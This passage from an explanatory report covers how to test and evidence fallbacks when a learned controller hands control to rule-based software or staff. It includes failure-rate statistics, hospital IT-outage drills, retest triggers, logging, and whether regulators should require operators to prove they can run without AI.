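- Operator awareness is the share of tests in which the operator can say, a minute after the handoff, who holds control and why.

The operator's explanation in the last measure matters because an operator who guesses between two controllers is right half the time. An operator who answers "the loop, because the network is down" has probably understood the situation.

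The size of the excursion also gives more information than a pass result alone. Ten tests that peak near 25°C and ten that peak near 26.9°C all pass, but a slightly slower valve would make the second ten fail.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a handoff fails with probability p, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

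(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Successes in a row | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were 1%, only about one in 20 series of 300 tests would have no failures. If one test fails, the owner needs about 473 tests in total to support the same claim of 1%. Even if the ten crash-free runs of each safety layer in the driving simulator counted as independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

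At one real handoff a month, collecting 300 would take 25 years. The bench can produce 300 in about six days of continuous running, but the result applies to the bench, where the room is simulated and there is no tired operator.

#### Repeating one scenario

Suppose ten kinds of fault are equally common and the handoff always fails for one of them, so the true failure rate is 10%. If that fault is not a network outage, an owner who tests the handoff by cutting the network 300 times will see no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%. Repeated tests add even less information with rule-based software, since an identical test usually gives an identical result. If the owner runs 30 different scenarios ten times each and the repeats always agree, the 300 runs count as only 30 results, and the failure rate could still be 10% even if every run passes.

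Repeats usually agree only in part. A common approximation is

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of repeats per scenario and r is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With 300 tests, ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 55, which puts the failure rate below about 5%. Changing the starting temperature, load and order of events between repeats is a cheap way to get more out of the same number of tests.

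#### Warning the staff

In the manual takeover, the operator spends five of the ten minutes noticing the alarm, finding out what failed and walking to the hall. An operator who knows about a drill in advance can wait beside the valves and skip all three steps. The drill then takes five minutes instead of ten, and at full load the room would peak at 24.5°C instead of 27°C.

A record without failures can be misleading if staff were warned before each drill. If staff succeed 99% of the time when warned and 80% when not, a series of 30 warned drills has a 74% chance of passing without a failure. Such a series would suggest a failure rate below 10%, although the rate in a real fault is 20%. Warned drills are still useful for teaching a procedure and finding missing equipment, but they can't measure how long staff take to notice and diagnose a fault.

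### Hospital exercises

The best-documented rehearsals are hospital drills for computer outages. These drills tested whether a hospital's fallback existed in practice as well as in its written plans, but none tested a handoff from a learned controller to rule-based software.

*Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, on 17 May 2022. It compressed the first 72 hours of a ransomware attack into three hours. The data centre, radiology, clinical chemistry and the pharmacy took part, along with the hospital's crisis managers. Only one or two people in each unit had helped plan the exercise, and the others came to it unprepared. A second shift practised with disconnected equipment and paper forms while normal work continued.

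The eight months of preparation revealed more problems than the exercise did. Over that time, the share of units with a written plan for a computer failure rose from 1.7% to 86.7%. The exercise then exposed faults that the planning had missed. Mobile reception was unreliable in parts of the buildings, and a closing video call failed because too many of the emergency phones had no internet access. Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that, during a computer failure, departments would on average manage only a quarter to a third of their normal work. The blood bank did best because it still worked mostly on paper.

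The hospital couldn't switch off its live network without endangering patients, so some faults may have stayed hidden. *When all computers shut down* describes a real attack on another hospital that exposed a fault a parallel exercise might miss: the staff contact lists were stored on the system that had failed.

A July 2024 drill in South Korea appeared more successful but is weaker evidence. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how 60 staff in a computer room guided seven simulated patients through a virtual copy of their hospital. All seven patients completed their visits, in 25 to 47 minutes. But the staff had been taught the backup programs beforehand, the network and internal messaging still worked in the scenario, and the real hospital sees about 3,500 outpatients a day, not seven. Bae and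 colleagues reasonably call the drill a proof of concept. It did reveal gaps in user permissions and in how the backup program classified prescriptions. By the paper's figures, it also took about 79 hours of staff time, compared with 150 for a conventional drill the year before.

Planned maintenance is a chance to test a handoff with the real system off. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports on a 90-minute shutdown at 2 am in a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff issued 22 prescriptions on the backup system, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each to complete. The orders and delays were real, though everyone had notice and the night was quiet. The owner of the data hall could likewise use every planned update of the learned controller as a handoff test.

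Practice seems to help. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss pharmacies each ran two exercises at least four months apart. They completed 69% of the expected actions the first time and 84% the second, and the time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. Four pharmacies are too few to show how much of the gain came from better preparation rather than from knowing what an exercise involves.

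Power and water utilities publish far less. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate vital control systems from other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. The agency's July 2026 guidance tells them to develop and test plans for this. It gives no evidence on how many operators could meet the three-month target.

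### When to test again

An old result stops being evidence when something it depended on has changed. The owner doesn't have to repeat the whole matrix each time:

- After a new version of the learned controller, repeat the tests for missed handoffs and false switches. The loop's recovery time needs a new test only if the new version can control more equipment than the old one.
- After changing a sensor, repeat every test in which that sensor fails or triggers a handoff.
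- When new staff arrive, repeat the manual takeover and the awareness questions on their shifts, without warning.
- After long disuse of a fallback, test it even if nothing else has changed.

Equipment that is rarely used can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the handwheels on the valves have a 1% chance of seizing each month, and only a test reveals it. With a yearly test, a seized wheel goes unnoticed for six months on average, so there is roughly a 6% chance that the wheels won't turn when the operator needs them. With a monthly test, the chance is about 0.5%.

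#### Logs for an investigator

After a failed handoff, an investigator has to reconstruct what each part of the plant received, decided and did. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. For the hall, the log also needs the software version, the monitor's scores, who held control and why control changed. It should record the proposed and corrected settings, the position the valves reached, what the operator's screen showed and what the operator did.

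The clocks have to agree, or the logs can put events in the wrong order. Suppose the box records a handoff at 14:05:00 and the learned controller records shutting the valves at 14:06:00. If the learned controller's clock is 90 seconds fast, then 30 seconds before the handoff it shut the valves, which may have caused the handoff.

The log must also keep working during the fault. When electronic records broke down in Swedish emergency departments, staff recorded data on paper or in a spreadsheet. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found a substantial rise in workload, but cautions that the change in record-keeping could have affected its comparison. A small recorder with its own battery and thermometer would avoid this problem in the hall.

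### Should operators have to prove they can run without AI?

A regulator could require operators of critical services to prove that they can run without AI for a set period, such as 72 hours. The argument for requiring proof is that operators can very easily claim to have a written fallback. Ulm's hospital had a general emergency plan, but hardly any of its units had a plan for losing their computers until someone organised an exercise.

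The data hall could pass the test fairly cheaply, since running on the loop for 72 hours would cost $216 in lost energy savings. The larger cost is the risk that a handoff fails during the test. If one handoff in 1,000 fails and a failure costs $1 million, switching to the loop and back carries an expected loss of $2,000. If the hall then has three real handoffs before the next test, the test pays for itself only if it lowers their failure rate by at least about 0.07 percentage points. That reduction is hard to achieve if the rate is already 0.1%, but easy if the fallback has decayed unnoticed and the rate has reached 1%, and the owner can't know which is true without testing.

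The problem is harder for hospitals, because patients wait if work falls to a third or a quarter of normal, and no regulator could reasonably demand full service for three days. The rule would have to state which services must continue and at what level. Pfenninger and colleagues add that exercises are expensive and that neither the German federal government nor the states pay for them.

The right length for a rehearsal is also unclear. A 20-year Dutch analysis that Bae and colleagues cite covers 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care, and hospitals resolved 92% of them within hours. But Pfenninger and colleagues quote an estimate that an average cyberattack on a health system leaves patients without adequate care for 19 days. A three-day rehearsal is long enough to involve every shift and use up some supplies, but it doesn't show that an organisation could last three weeks.

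A more basic objection is that a 72-hour run contains only one handoff away from the AI. By the formula above, one success shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. Operators would also choose a mild week and bring in extra staff, so passing in April would be weak evidence that the plant could cope in a July heatwave. The rule could do harm if it forced a plant to switch off its learned controller while the conventional fallback was out of service.

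A requirement therefore makes more sense if it tests endurance and switching separately. One long run a year, at a stated level of service, would show whether people and supplies last. Short drills without warning would show whether the handoff works, and the operator would have to report failures as well as successes. For a plant whose failure could kill people, these tests seem a reasonable condition for permission to depend on AI. For the data hall, where the main loss is money, the decision can probably stay with the owner and the insurer. Even with a drill every month, the hall would need two and a half years to collect 30 results.
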